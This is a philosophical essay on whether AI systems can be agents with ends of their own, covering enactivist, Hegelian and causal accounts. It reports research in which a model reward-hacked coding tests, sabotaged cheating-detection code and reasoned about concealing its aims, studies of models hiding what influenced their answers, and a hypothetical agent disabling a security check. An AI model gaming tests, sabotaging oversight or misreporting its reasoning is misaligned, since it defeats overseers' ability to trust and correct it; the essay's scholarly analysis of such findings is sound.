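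The passages support this reading less firmly than Meyer suggests. Section 7 may mean only that the woman can step back from her decision and revise it, which she could do in a deterministic world if she came across a new reason. The passage about living things also fits a deterministic world, since an organism can transform what acts on it through its own inner causes. Hegel also sees an inadequate kind of self-causation in one billiard ball striking another, so a thing can be a cause of itself without being free from earlier causes.

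Meyer's definition of strong determinism raises a further problem because it mentions only *external* causes. If the woman's decision came entirely from her own earlier thoughts, strong determinism as he defines it would be false, yet those thoughts might still have left her only one possible decision. He therefore needs another argument to get from self-determination to indeterminism. He also suggests that weak determinism may answer the objection that an undetermined decision is just luck. But weak determinism ensures only that her decision will have regular effects, and does not explain why she decided to stay when, with exactly the same past, she might have gone.

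Meyer mainly addresses the question of inventory. He holds that the world must contain agents that begin changes themselves, as well as events that follow from earlier external events. These agents are still efficient causes in Aristotle's broad sense, so his view does not require a different kind of cause. It does conflict with the completeness of physics, at least in its deterministic form, because an undetermined decision that moves the woman's body would produce a physical event without a sufficient earlier physical cause. If physics fixes only probabilities, her decisions might fit them, but Meyer would still have to explain how her settling the matter differs from one of the possible outcomes simply occurring.

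## Whether an artificial system can have ends of its own

A machine might fail to be an agent even if physical causes leave agents plenty to do, because all its ends might belong to somebody else. A plough breaks up soil for the farmer's sake, and a program that books flights seems to do so for the traveller's. Several philosophers and biologists have developed this thought into an argument against artificial agency:

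1. An agent's ends must be its own.
2. A system's ends are its own only if they arise from its self-maintaining organisation.
3. The ends of an artificial system come from the people who design and use it.
4. So an artificial system is not an agent.

The argument that an artificial system has no ends of its own because they come from its designer is incomplete. An end could come from a designer and also arise from a self-maintaining organisation. Shepherds bred border collies to herd sheep, but a collie keeps itself alive like any other dog. The argument therefore also needs the premise that artificial systems do not maintain themselves, and an explanation of why that matters.

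### Mimicry and borrowed goals

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from biology. An organism's first goal is to keep producing itself, and nobody gave it that goal. A program's instructions, data and computer all come from outside, so Jaeger concludes that it either acts on behalf of a person or organisation or does not act at all. He makes no exception for large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Their task of completing phrases is very general, but he thinks people still set it. He would rename artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry" and stop calling programs agents.

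Jaeger also thinks that making programs bigger would not give them agency. Engineers keep software and hardware as separate as possible so that one computer can run any program. In a cell, by contrast, the genes encode the enzymes that read them, so the "software" helps to build the "hardware" it needs. He thinks agency depends on this kind of organisation.

*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the enactivist reasoning behind the second premise. On this reasoning, a system that makes itself a distinct individual thereby acquires norms of viability, and it becomes the source of an action when it regulates its dealings with its surroundings by those norms. A flight-booking program also has a norm, since it can book the wrong flight, but that norm has nothing to do with keeping the program in existence.

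In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa agrees that the goals of artificial systems belong to people, but still grants these systems a minimal kind of agency. On the definition she adopts, a minimal agent is distinct from its surroundings and does something by itself according to some goal or norm, which need not be its own. Her example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. When the information is ambiguous, the program overestimates the risk of self-harm, which makes sense only because its designers want people to seek help. It may set itself sub-goals, but these serve the goal its designers chose. Popa's main concern is responsibility. She argues that if people describe only the program's operations and leave out the goals behind them, nobody will seem responsible when it does harm.

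Popa therefore accepts the third premise and rejects the first, at least for minimal agency. The first premise seems too strong. An interpreter who translates a speech she despises is acting, even though she is trying to convey the speaker's message. But she took the job for reasons of her own, perhaps to pay her rent. A better premise would be that an agent must have *some* ends of its own, for the sake of which it can take on other people's. The monitoring program has no end of its own that would be served by its user getting help.

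López-Díaz and Gershenson reach a less absolute verdict. They note that people specify a conventional machine's sensors, tasks and criteria of success, even if the machine learns. But they propose several measurements of agency instead of a single test, so a machine can score highly for skill and poorly for making and maintaining the parts that interpret its signals. One measure divides an improvement in skill by the data, energy, development and time it required, but counts the improvement only while the learner remains viable. A chess program can improve greatly without doing anything to keep itself in existence, so it is unclear what viability would mean for it.

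### Breeding, selection and upbringing

Organisms also get their ends from outside. Bacteria tend to swim towards food because of natural selection, and the woman who walks for her health got many of her values from parents and teachers. If an end that comes from outside can't be one's own, there may be no agents.

Popa replies that natural selection only makes a trait look designed for a purpose, whereas designers really do give artificial systems their tasks. The difference is real, but it is not obvious why it should decide who owns an end. Popa applies the distinction even to living things. If scientists made organisms that could reproduce, perhaps to avoid making each generation from scratch, she thinks the research project's goals would still explain the offspring and their behavior. Jaeger's view suggests the opposite, since an organism that manufactured itself would meet his condition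 wherever it came from. He predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

The collie example supports Jaeger. Shepherds' goals explain why collies exist and why they herd, but a hungry collie looks for food on its own behalf. Or suppose a chemist assembled an exact molecular copy of an *E. coli* bacterium. The copy would swim towards the same nutrients and die without them, so if the original has ends, it would be strange to deny them to the copy. A philosopher who thinks that functions depend on evolutionary history might deny that the copy has ends, but would then have to say that two identical cells differ in whether starving is bad for them. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, makes the more general point that engineers can design systems unlike anything in biology, so the question of what agency consists in can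 be separated from questions about how it evolved.

So the third premise does not establish much as a claim about origins. The argument has to rely on how an artificial system is organised now.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) compare current AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. They argue that training, data and feedback impose values that these systems cannot critically revise. A person can ask whether what her parents taught her is right, and that is how the values she keeps become her own.

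This is a plausible account of ownership in people, but it differs from the one in the second premise. A bacterium cannot revise its values either, yet Formosa and colleagues count it as a basic agent because it pursues its own survival. If self-maintenance is enough for the bacterium but critical reflection is what matters for the woman, defenders of the argument are using two standards. A machine that could question its goals but not repair itself would meet the second standard. Defenders can answer that reflection makes ends one's own only in a being that already has some ends through self-maintenance, but this claim needs further argument. Reflection also does not take anyone back to values with no outside source, because the woman judges her parents' teaching by other things she learned, some of them from her parents.

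### An aim nobody intended

Jaeger describes a language model as a system that people programmed to complete phrases. But we cannot infer a trained system's ends from its training objective, because the process that shapes a system can favour one thing while the system pursues another. For example, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reported an experiment on this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model earned its reward by passing automatic tests, and one way to cheat was to make the program stop early and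 signal that it had passed. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. They then tested it on quite different tasks. When asked to help with code for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear well-behaved while concealing other aims.

Nobody had asked for sabotage or rewarded it during training. The cheating was unsurprising because the researchers had supplied documents about it, but the wider misconduct was a by-product. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it continued to cheat but showed much less of the other misconduct.

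Popa treats unwanted behaviour as a problem of design. In one of her examples, a Mars rover learns its own ways of exploring and falls into a hole, failing at the goal its designers gave it. In another, a toy robot learns to run around an apartment and injures a child. It entertains the child but violates a safety norm that its designers should have built in. Her approach assigns responsibility sensibly, and it would also make Anthropic responsible for its model. But the sabotage is harder to describe as a failure to explore or a missing safety rule. If the model really was trying to keep people from detecting its cheating, the aim that explains the sabotage was not one of its designers' aims.

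Showing that a model's apparent aim was not its designer's does not show that the aim was the model's own, because there may be no aim at all. A watch that runs fast because of a rough gear does something its maker did not intend, but it has no aim of running fast.

A historical account of function, such as Karen Neander's for biology, gives a mixed answer. Training strengthened the model's tendency to cheat because cheating passed the tests, so passing the tests could be that tendency's function, as pumping blood is the heart's. Training did not strengthen any tendency to sabotage detection tools, so on this account the sabotage is more like the heart's thumping, which is a by-product. But behaviour that arises from a by-product can still be purposeful. People's ability to do algebra is probably a by-product of evolution, yet a student who solves an equation is trying to solve it. Whether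 the model was trying to conceal anything depends on what was guiding its behaviour at the time.

The remedy shows that a sentence from the trainers made a large difference, but this is weak evidence that the aim was not the model's own. Creatures that learn normally depend on how others present a lesson. A child who learns to take things in a game where stealing is allowed, for example, will probably turn out differently from one who learns that she can get away with theft. A stronger objection, from Jaeger, is that the model has nothing at stake. On his view, if the researchers detected its cheating and deleted it, this would not be bad for the model, because it was never working to keep itself alive.

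### Servers, robots and cells

An artificial system would meet Jaeger's condition if it produced and maintained itself. Jaeger says an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals, and he sees three obstacles. First, nobody knows what computer architecture would produce such goals. Second, engineers would have to give up the separation of hardware and software, and chips modelled on nerve cells are only a tiny step in that direction. Third, they would need much more adaptable materials. Some existing circuits can change their connections while they run, but only within limits that people fixed in advance.

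A program could obtain hardware without making any. Suppose it earned money by translating documents and spent it on renting processors in a data centre, moving whenever its contract ran out. It would depend on chip factories, power stations and technicians, but the woman also depends on farmers and plumbers, and closure has never required a system to supply its own raw materials. The objection is that the processors are constraints in Montévil and Mossio's sense, not raw materials, so closure requires the system to help maintain them. The program's rent contributes to this, but the data centre would rent the same processors to somebody else if the program stopped paying, whereas the woman's liver would eventually fail if she stopped eating.

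The contrast is one of degree. A program might own a data centre and pay technicians to replace its worn-out parts. It would then maintain its hardware through the work of people who had their own reasons for doing it. A person who relies on surgeons and a pacemaker is in a slightly similar position, although her body still does most of the work. The concept of closure includes no rule about how much of the work a system may leave to others.

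Robots that rebuild themselves come closer in one respect, because they handle their own physical parts. In 2025, Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University described robots built from bars that lengthen, shorten and join together by magnets. A pyramid-shaped robot of six bars added a seventh, used it like a walking stick, and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. But the robot can take in only bars that people have already manufactured with motors and batteries inside, whereas an animal breaks down its food and makes new tissue from the pieces.

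Chemists have come even closer to making an artificial system with ends of its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson discuss a 2025 study in which Katla and colleagues used light to start a reaction that links molecules into long chains, which assemble into small hollow sacs. The sacs grow and multiply without any biological components. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not count them as agents, because the sacs do not make parts that interpret signals and there is no evidence that they prepare for future conditions. People also choose the ingredients and provide the light. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that nobody has yet built a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

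Xenobots are small moving bodies that researchers make from living cells, originally a frog's, which continue to repair and feed themselves. López-Díaz and Gershenson call them stress tests for their theory, because it is hard to tell how much of a xenobot's organisation comes from engineers and how much from the cells. But if a xenobot has ends of its own, they may come entirely from organisation that the frog's cells already had. Xenobots would then show that people can rearrange agents, but would not show that people can make one from nonliving material.

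### Simulated self-production

Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production. He doubts that they can do so completely, but that is the disputed question about closure and computability. He also argues, independently of that dispute, that a simulated cell spends no energy to stay in existence. Its user can switch it off for a year and reload it unharmed, whereas a real cell would usually die if its chemistry stopped for long.

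This is right about a simulated membrane, which is a set of numbers and encloses nothing. But not everything a computer does is only a simulation, since a simulated calculator really adds. Self-production consists in making physical parts, so simulating it is like simulating a storm, which makes nobody wet. If having ends requires self-production, then a simulated organism has only simulated ends. If having ends depends instead on how a system uses information to guide what it does, a program might really have them, just as the calculator really adds.

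Some software also does physical work on its own behalf, or something close to it. A computer virus physically changes a disk when it writes copies of itself there, and some viruses restore files that a user deletes, so the virus persists because of what it does. This is real self-copying, but it falls well short of self-production, because the virus uses a computer it cannot build or repair. Whether a process does something or only simulates it therefore depends on what the process produces and whether that product helps the process continue, not on whether it is software or hardware.

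### Agency without a stake in survival

All of this matters only if the second premise is true. People sometimes pursue ends that do nothing for their survival, as the woman would if she gave her brother a kidney. In a footnote on such cases, Jaeger says that when animals sacrifice themselves, it is usually for offspring, relatives or others of their species, and that human suicide takes considerable effort because people must overcome an instinct to survive. That may explain why the cases are rare. But the people in them are still agents, and their actions are their own, even though those actions work against the organisation that is supposed to make their ends their own.

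Defenders can reply that only a being that maintains itself could acquire ends that conflict with its self-maintenance. Self-maintenance is then a condition for acquiring ends but no longer the source of each one. Suppose the woman discovered that nothing could injure or kill her and that she no longer needed to eat. Her survival would be guaranteed, so she would have no stake in it, but she could still decide to visit her brother. It is hard to believe that she would no longer be an agent.

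van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose conditions that make no mention of survival. They define agents as systems whose actions and goals always depend on three things: the history they can draw on, a repertoire that adapts, and their surroundings. They suggest that engineers could perhaps build such an agent by combining two existing designs. One uses a language model to run characters who remember events and plan their days in a simulated town, and the other, Coscientist, uses language models to plan and carry out chemistry experiments. Wong adds that even if artificial agency were in some sense parasitic on human agency, the artificial systems would still be acting.

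A more ambitious proposal, written in 2025 and published the following January, claims that artificial systems can already have objectives of their own. Haidemariam, in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, calls this synthetic teleology, the engineered capacity to represent, pursue and revise goals through repeated self-evaluation. The central idea takes two equations:

Δ = Eval(G, S)

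G at the next moment = f(G, S, Δ, E)

G is the current goal and S is the situation as the system represents it. Eval measures the discrepancy between them, Δ, and f then revises the goal, subject to constraints E, such as a time limit, a safety rule or a user's preferences. In Haidemariam's example, a program starts with the goal of writing a survey of "agentic AI" in finance, finds very little literature on it, and changes the goal to a survey of agentic AI in general with a section on finance. Ordinary optimisation would keep the original goal and look for better ways to reach it.

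Haidemariam says that a goal is the system's own when internal feedback, rather than a direct command, governs whether the system keeps, revises or abandons it. The definition is meant to be functional and to imply neither consciousness nor biological viability. But it is so weak that a thermostat can meet it. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and has a rule that lowers the target by 1 degree, though never below 16, if the room is more than 2 degrees too cold after an hour. If the room is then at 17 degrees, it is 3 degrees too cold, and the target drops to 19. The new target results from internal feedback, and the thermostat will hold to it when somebody opens a window. By this definition the thermostat has a goal of its own, although an engineer wrote the rule to save the householder money.

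The survey program is much more capable, but somebody gave it its first goal and its ways of evaluating and revising goals. Popa would call its new plan a sub-goal, because the plan still serves the goal of giving the user a useful survey. Haidemariam accepts that design sets the starting point, but argues that after later interactions and revisions the purpose is no longer only the designer's. This could be true of a system that revised its standards of evaluation as well as its plans. The system would need some standard for revising the others, and that standard would have come from somewhere, but the same is true of a person who reconsiders her upbringing.

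Defenders of the second premise can answer that revising a goal, however thoroughly, gives the system no reason to care whether it succeeds. If the survey is poor, for example, the harm falls on its readers and not on the program. Jaeger argues that an algorithm cannot want or need anything because it is not alive.

An agent's end can fail without any loss to the agent. Suppose a woman leaves money in her will to a school abroad, and after her death a lawyer steals it. Her attempt to help the school failed, although the theft never affected her health, finances or feelings. Helping the school was her end because she cared about it. Those who ground ends in self-maintenance may reply that only living things can care, and every known example of caring does come from a living thing. But they would still have to explain how self-maintenance produces caring. A bacterium maintains itself as fully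 as the woman did and presumably cares about nothing, so the explanation must involve something besides self-maintenance. Nobody has shown that this further thing could exist only in a body that makes its own parts.

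## Tests of agency and what current AI systems show

If an agent need not maintain itself, a machine might qualify because of how it acts, wherever its goals came from. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for this. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing what to do) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm meets this definition because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers cared less about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

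### A mouse on ice

In their smallest example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

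0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Choosing left gives it a chance of only 0.3. If someone changes the ice or moves the cheese, the better choice may change too:

| Chance of reaching the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

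After enough trials, a mouse that can learn will switch to the left in the second and third cases. Kenton and colleagues represent this with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. For each of these three variables, they add a second variable that controls how the first is determined: the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds on where the cheese is. Since the rule changes when the ice or the odds change, arrows also run from the ice and the odds to the rule. A row of dominoes has no such arrows, because how the first domino falls does not depend on what the last one would do.

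These extra arrows run from later stages of the process to an earlier one, just as an end seems to influence the steps that lead to it. But the mouse adjusts its rule based on previous trials, so nothing travels back in time.

The method also separates ends from means. If the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means. Nothing else in the graph depends on the cheese, and the mouse still responds to changes in the cheese's location as long as its choice can affect whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore label the cheese as the end.

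Kenton and colleagues' method helps anyone who wants to explain agency by efficient causes. An interventionist could already tell that the woman who walks every morning does so for her health and that her worn-out shoes are a side effect, but only by asking what she would do if her beliefs changed. Kenton and colleagues can identify the end an activity serves from how behaviour changes over repeated trials, without first deciding whether the system has beliefs.

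### What a Hegelian would find missing

As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If she leaves out the cheese, the method labels the mouse's position as its end, and the mouse seems to want to be on the right for its own sake. If she adds the mouse's hunger, the method may label the cheese as a means. The results are still not arbitrary, because the mouse's behaviour settles the labels once she has chosen the variables. But a Hegelian will say that the modeller decides where the series of means and ends stops in the graph, whereas in a mouse it stops at the mouse's own life, which the food sustains.

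The method also tests for a system's ends but not for whether the system could reconsider them. To prove that the method labels systems correctly, Kenton and colleagues assume that each agent always does what best serves a given utility, a number that measures how well the agent has done. This assumption leaves out what the woman did when she gave up a job abroad to stay with her father. She stepped back from both desires and asked which one to act on. Hegel thought that nobody has a free will without this ability. One could add a variable for her deeper values and treat the job and her father as means to them, but she could step back from those values too.

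A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody had rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat *together with* the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Hegel would call the thermostat's purpose external. A bacterium would presumably fail too, since it would keep swimming towards a nutrient that had become poisonous. A program that learns therefore ranks above a bacterium on this test, but below it on theories based on self-maintenance.

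Kenton and colleagues say that a program trained by reward will generally fail their test of agency once training is over, because its policy no longer changes. A language model's parameters are usually fixed in use as well, yet it responds to what people tell it. If a programmer warns it that a command now deletes files, it will probably choose another command. Whether its policy has changed depends on how the policy is described. The policy is the same if it means the complete rule that maps every possible message to a response, but it has changed if it means the model's way of doing this task. The same difficulty arises for people, since one could describe a woman's character as a fixed rule for responding to news.

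### Grading a programming agent

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, gives a language model access to a programmer's files and commands. If a programmer asks it to fix an online shop that charges some customers twice, it searches the code, changes a file, runs the shop's automated tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass.

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces the question of whether such a system is an agent with a profile on five dimensions. His criteria give roughly this result:

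| Dimension | What it requires | The programming agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some state in varied situations, despite disturbances | Resumes the repair after each error |
| Autonomy | Starting by itself, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Usually waits for a request, then works alone |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without somebody else's help | Edits files and runs programs, often under supervision |
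| Planning | Choosing steps for the sake of later results | Clear within a single task |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons as reasons | Disputed |

Dung rated ChatGPT low on autonomy and efficacy because it waited for a prompt and then produced only text. Access to tools improves efficacy more than autonomy. He considers minimal goal-directedness necessary for any agency, but this requirement is easy to meet. A system has it whenever attributing goals to the system helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. The higher grade of goal-directedness requires a system to represent how good an outcome is separately from which actions lead to it. Psychologists test animals for this by making a food unpleasant after an animal has learned to work for it. If the animal stops working before it has had a chance to learn that the work no longer brings anything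 it wants, it was working for the food and not just from habit.

Dung counts a system as highly autonomous only if it can develop new goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) propose a similar list of seven capacities. They say in a July 2026 update that people still mostly set the goals of AI agents, though the agents are free to form sub-goals and plans. Chai and Railton do not think that having goals set by people disqualifies these systems as agents, and they grant even a robotic vacuum cleaner some claim to agency. Formosa and colleagues conclude that current systems lack genuine agency, though they do not rule it out for future ones. Much of this disagreement is about how much a system must be able to do to count as an agent, and a profile at least shows which capacities each side has in mind.

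List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, asks for more than goal-directed behaviour. A system has free will, on his account, if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
3. *Causal control*: those beliefs and desires are the difference-making causes of what it does.

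The programming agent plausibly meets the first condition. A programmer can best explain why it opened the payments file by saying that it thought the fault was there and was trying to remove it. Critics object that language models seem to have no stable beliefs, because they give different answers to different users. List replies that this is largely an empirical matter and cites a study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates.

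The second condition looks harder to meet, since a computer's exact state, including any random numbers it uses, normally fixes its next step. List answers that possibility depends on the level of description. A programmer might describe an agent's state as "thinks the fault is in the payments file and wants to remove it". Thousands of patterns of electrical charge could realise this state. Some would lead the agent to rewrite the file and others to delete one line, so both actions are possible *given the state described at that level*. This sense of "possible" is coherent and makes free will compatible with a deterministic machine. It will not satisfy libertarians such as Meyer, who want more than one outcome to be possible given everything about the past.

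The third condition repeats the test that List developed with Menzies. If the agent had thought the fault was elsewhere, it would have edited another file. If the pattern of electrical charge had been slightly different but the agent had still suspected the payments file, it would still have edited that file. So in this case the belief, rather than any particular pattern of charge, makes the difference to which file the agent edits.

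List therefore relies heavily on the first condition, and the way he applies it is open to doubt. He denies free will to a chess computer because people can explain its play equally well as a function from board positions to moves. But nobody could write that function out in full, and he concedes in a footnote that an explanation that has to mention the computer's objective may still involve choice. Dung, by contrast, says that a chess program has the goal of capturing a queen. If the programming agent differs from the chess computer only in being harder for people to explain in other terms, free will would depend partly on the limits of human explanation. List can reply that explanation is only evidence of the capacities, but then he needs to say more about what they are.

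The two accounts also disagree about prompting. Dung treats a system's need for a prompt as a lack of autonomy. List compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant rather than absent. The comparison works for an agent that pursues a task for hours once somebody has prompted it. It is less convincing about where the task came from, since an animal that wakes up looks for food without being told to.

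### Measuring goals inside a model

*Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, treats agency as goal-directedness, or acting "as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction". Task success is a poor measure of goal-directedness, because a model may fail for lack of skill or for lack of effort. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to distinguish lack of skill from lack of effort. They gave models tasks with simulated blocks, such as building a tall tower when the blocks' heights were uncertain. They also tested each skill the tasks required separately and calculated how well the model could do if it used all of them.

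Suppose aimless stacking would produce a tower 10 units high, and a model builds one 25 units high when, judging by its separate skills, it could reach 30. The model has covered 15 of the 20 units between the aimless height and its best possible height, or three quarters. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested fell short of their full ability. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and telling it to try harder made only a moderate difference.

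A sceptic about AI agency can accept these results, since the researchers chose the goal. A low score would not show that a model had other aims, because a fault can also make a system perform below its ability. But the consistency across tasks suggests that goal-directedness is a feature of the model, distinct from its skill.

Other experiments examine a model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". They found activity representing "rabbit" before the model began the second line, which it ended with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending with "habit". When they inserted activity representing "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

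In this experiment, a representation of the last word helped determine the words before it, and changing the representation changed those words. Kenton's test and List's third condition both require this sort of evidence. The experiment is also a small example of something happening for the sake of a later result through efficient causes alone. Someone who holds that only living things have ends can accept the experiment and say that the model was carrying out a plan for a poem that only people wanted. But the experiment makes it harder to maintain that the model merely picks one likely word after another without planning ahead.

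### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An agent that acts for reasons should be able to state them, at least sometimes. Davidson argued that a reason someone acts on must cause the act as well as justify it, so a plausible explanation from a model does not show that it acted for the reason it gave. Researchers can test whether a possible reason affects the model's answer by adding or removing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

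In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions without and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. They also trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

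Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal process estimated the rough size of the sum and another computed the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

The gap varies between models and tests. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A, and looked for models that systematically defended the same answer to both. They found this in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model did very well on this test and badly on the hint test, so no single number measures how far to trust a model's reasons. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later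 ones may do better or worse.

People also fail such tests. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right, yet none of them gave its position as a reason. Nobody concludes from this that shoppers are not agents, so a machine's false explanation does not prove that it had no reason for acting. The experiments do show that a model may not have acted for the reason it gave, however sensible its explanation.

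### Answering for a deed

Suppose the programming agent stops the double charges by switching off a security check. When the programmer asks why, it answers that the check was making each payment run twice. She objects that customers' card details are now exposed, and it agrees and restores the check. It has given a reason and accepted a better one. On Pippin's theory, agents are those who have a standing among people who give and accept reasons, so the programmer may seem to have already recognised the machine as an agent.

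One conversation is not enough for that. To be answerable for what it did, the agent must have acted on the reason it gave, which the hint experiments make uncertain. Its concession must also affect what it does later. If it switches off another security check in a new conversation the next day, the programmer has changed its output without getting it to take responsibility. She can save an instruction that it will read each time, and this may work well, but then she is the one ensuring that it acts on its concession.

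van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, describes such arrangements as a "collaborative agent" made up of a person and a machine. Writing in 2023 about chatbots, she argues that a language model produces meaningful text only together with a user, who has to choose the prompts and judge the results. The model is a dependent part of this larger agent, and the person supervises it. On this view, the machine borrows its user's standing, as a rubber stamp borrows the standing of the official who uses it.

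This is a better fit for a person who checks every sentence than for one who leaves a programming agent to work overnight. The second person still chose the task and may have to apologise for the result, but she did not supervise the agent's decision to switch off the security check. Sharing a goal does not make two parties one agent either, since two people carrying a piano remain two people. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this error in their own method, which assigns all decisions to a single agent when a person and a robot serve exactly the same utility.

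A secretary who signs letters for her employer borrows his standing, but she also has her own. She can refuse to sign a fraudulent letter, and people can blame her if she signs it. Language models also refuse some requests, which shows that they are not simply extensions of the user, but they may be borrowing the standing of the company that trained them to refuse. To find out whether a model was doing more than following the company's rule, one would have to test whether it could defend its refusal against new objections, give it up for good reasons, and hold to it under mere pressure.

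List compares AI systems to corporations, which people hold answerable even though they are not alive. A corporation can pay compensation, change its policies and last long enough for people to hold it to its promises. Lawmakers could give a machine some of these features, for instance by requiring it to have a fund for damages. That would settle who pays, but it would not give the machine the ability to weigh reasons, just as denying enslaved people legal standing did not take that ability from them. List himself says that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires moral understanding.

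Recognition has to be mutual, so the programming agent would also have to hold the programmer answerable. Producing a sentence of reproach is too easy to count as doing so. The agent might instead stop relying on her word after she had misled it, and trust her again once she had explained herself. Researchers could look for such behaviour, but it would be evidence of recognition only if the machine cared about her explanation as well as using it to predict her next move, and behaviour alone may not show whether it does.

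### Hegel for and against machine minds

Jensen Suther uses Hegel to deny that current machines are intelligent. In *What Hegel Has to Teach Us about AI*, on the Blog of the APA (2023), he argues that intelligence begins with a living thing's need to maintain itself. Iron rusts in response to moisture without intending to, whereas a lion treats a gazelle as prey because it has to eat. Human reason, on his reading, is a reflective way of being an animal, in which people maintain themselves under shared norms that they can question and revise. He concludes that creating artificial intelligence requires creating artificial life.

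Suther adds that driving a car means being aware of driving, trying to do it well, and being able to justify one's driving to other people on the road. This is a good account of acting under a norm, but it doesn't mention metabolism. He connects norms to metabolism by claiming that people follow norms for the sake of their flourishing as social animals. That may explain why human beings reason, though it doesn't show that nothing else could. He also contrasts judgement with predicting likely words, but training a system to predict words does not by itself determine how the system will make its predictions, as the rhyming couplet shows.

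Katherine Everitt reaches a similar verdict from the opposite starting point. In *Intelligence is Always Artificial*, on the same blog (2025), she says that for Hegel nothing about intelligence is natural, so being artificial cannot count against a machine. *The Will of AI*, in the APA's newsletter, summarises her complaint as that AI is not artificial *enough*, because it cannot externalise itself, step outside its algorithms or support contradiction. Stepping outside its algorithms could mean breaking the rules that govern a system's physical workings, which people cannot do either. It could also mean questioning a rule one has been following, which a machine might do while its circuits worked as usual.

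Contrary to both of them, *Hegel and the AI Mind*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), suggests that advanced AI might think its way to freedom. According to the essay, sufficiently intelligent systems would pursue freedom for its own sake, because a mind that understands itself comes to demand moral autonomy. The essay calls this a "metaphysical" problem for people who want AI to share human aims. On this view, careful training would not stop such systems from seeking freedom, since Kant held that nobody can impose the moral law on a rational will from outside.

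The prediction assumes a system that is self-conscious, not just able to describe itself, and intelligence alone may not produce self-consciousness. Deployed agents have already pursued aims outside their instructions, but an agent can evade a restriction merely to finish its assigned task. The essay's argument also depends on a particular idea of freedom. It cites the Terror of the French Revolution as a failure of alignment, but Hegel traced the Terror to a lesser freedom, which he called the freedom of the void. A system that became free in Hegel's fuller sense might keep many of the commitments its makers gave it because it saw good reasons for them, and it could reject those for which it found none.
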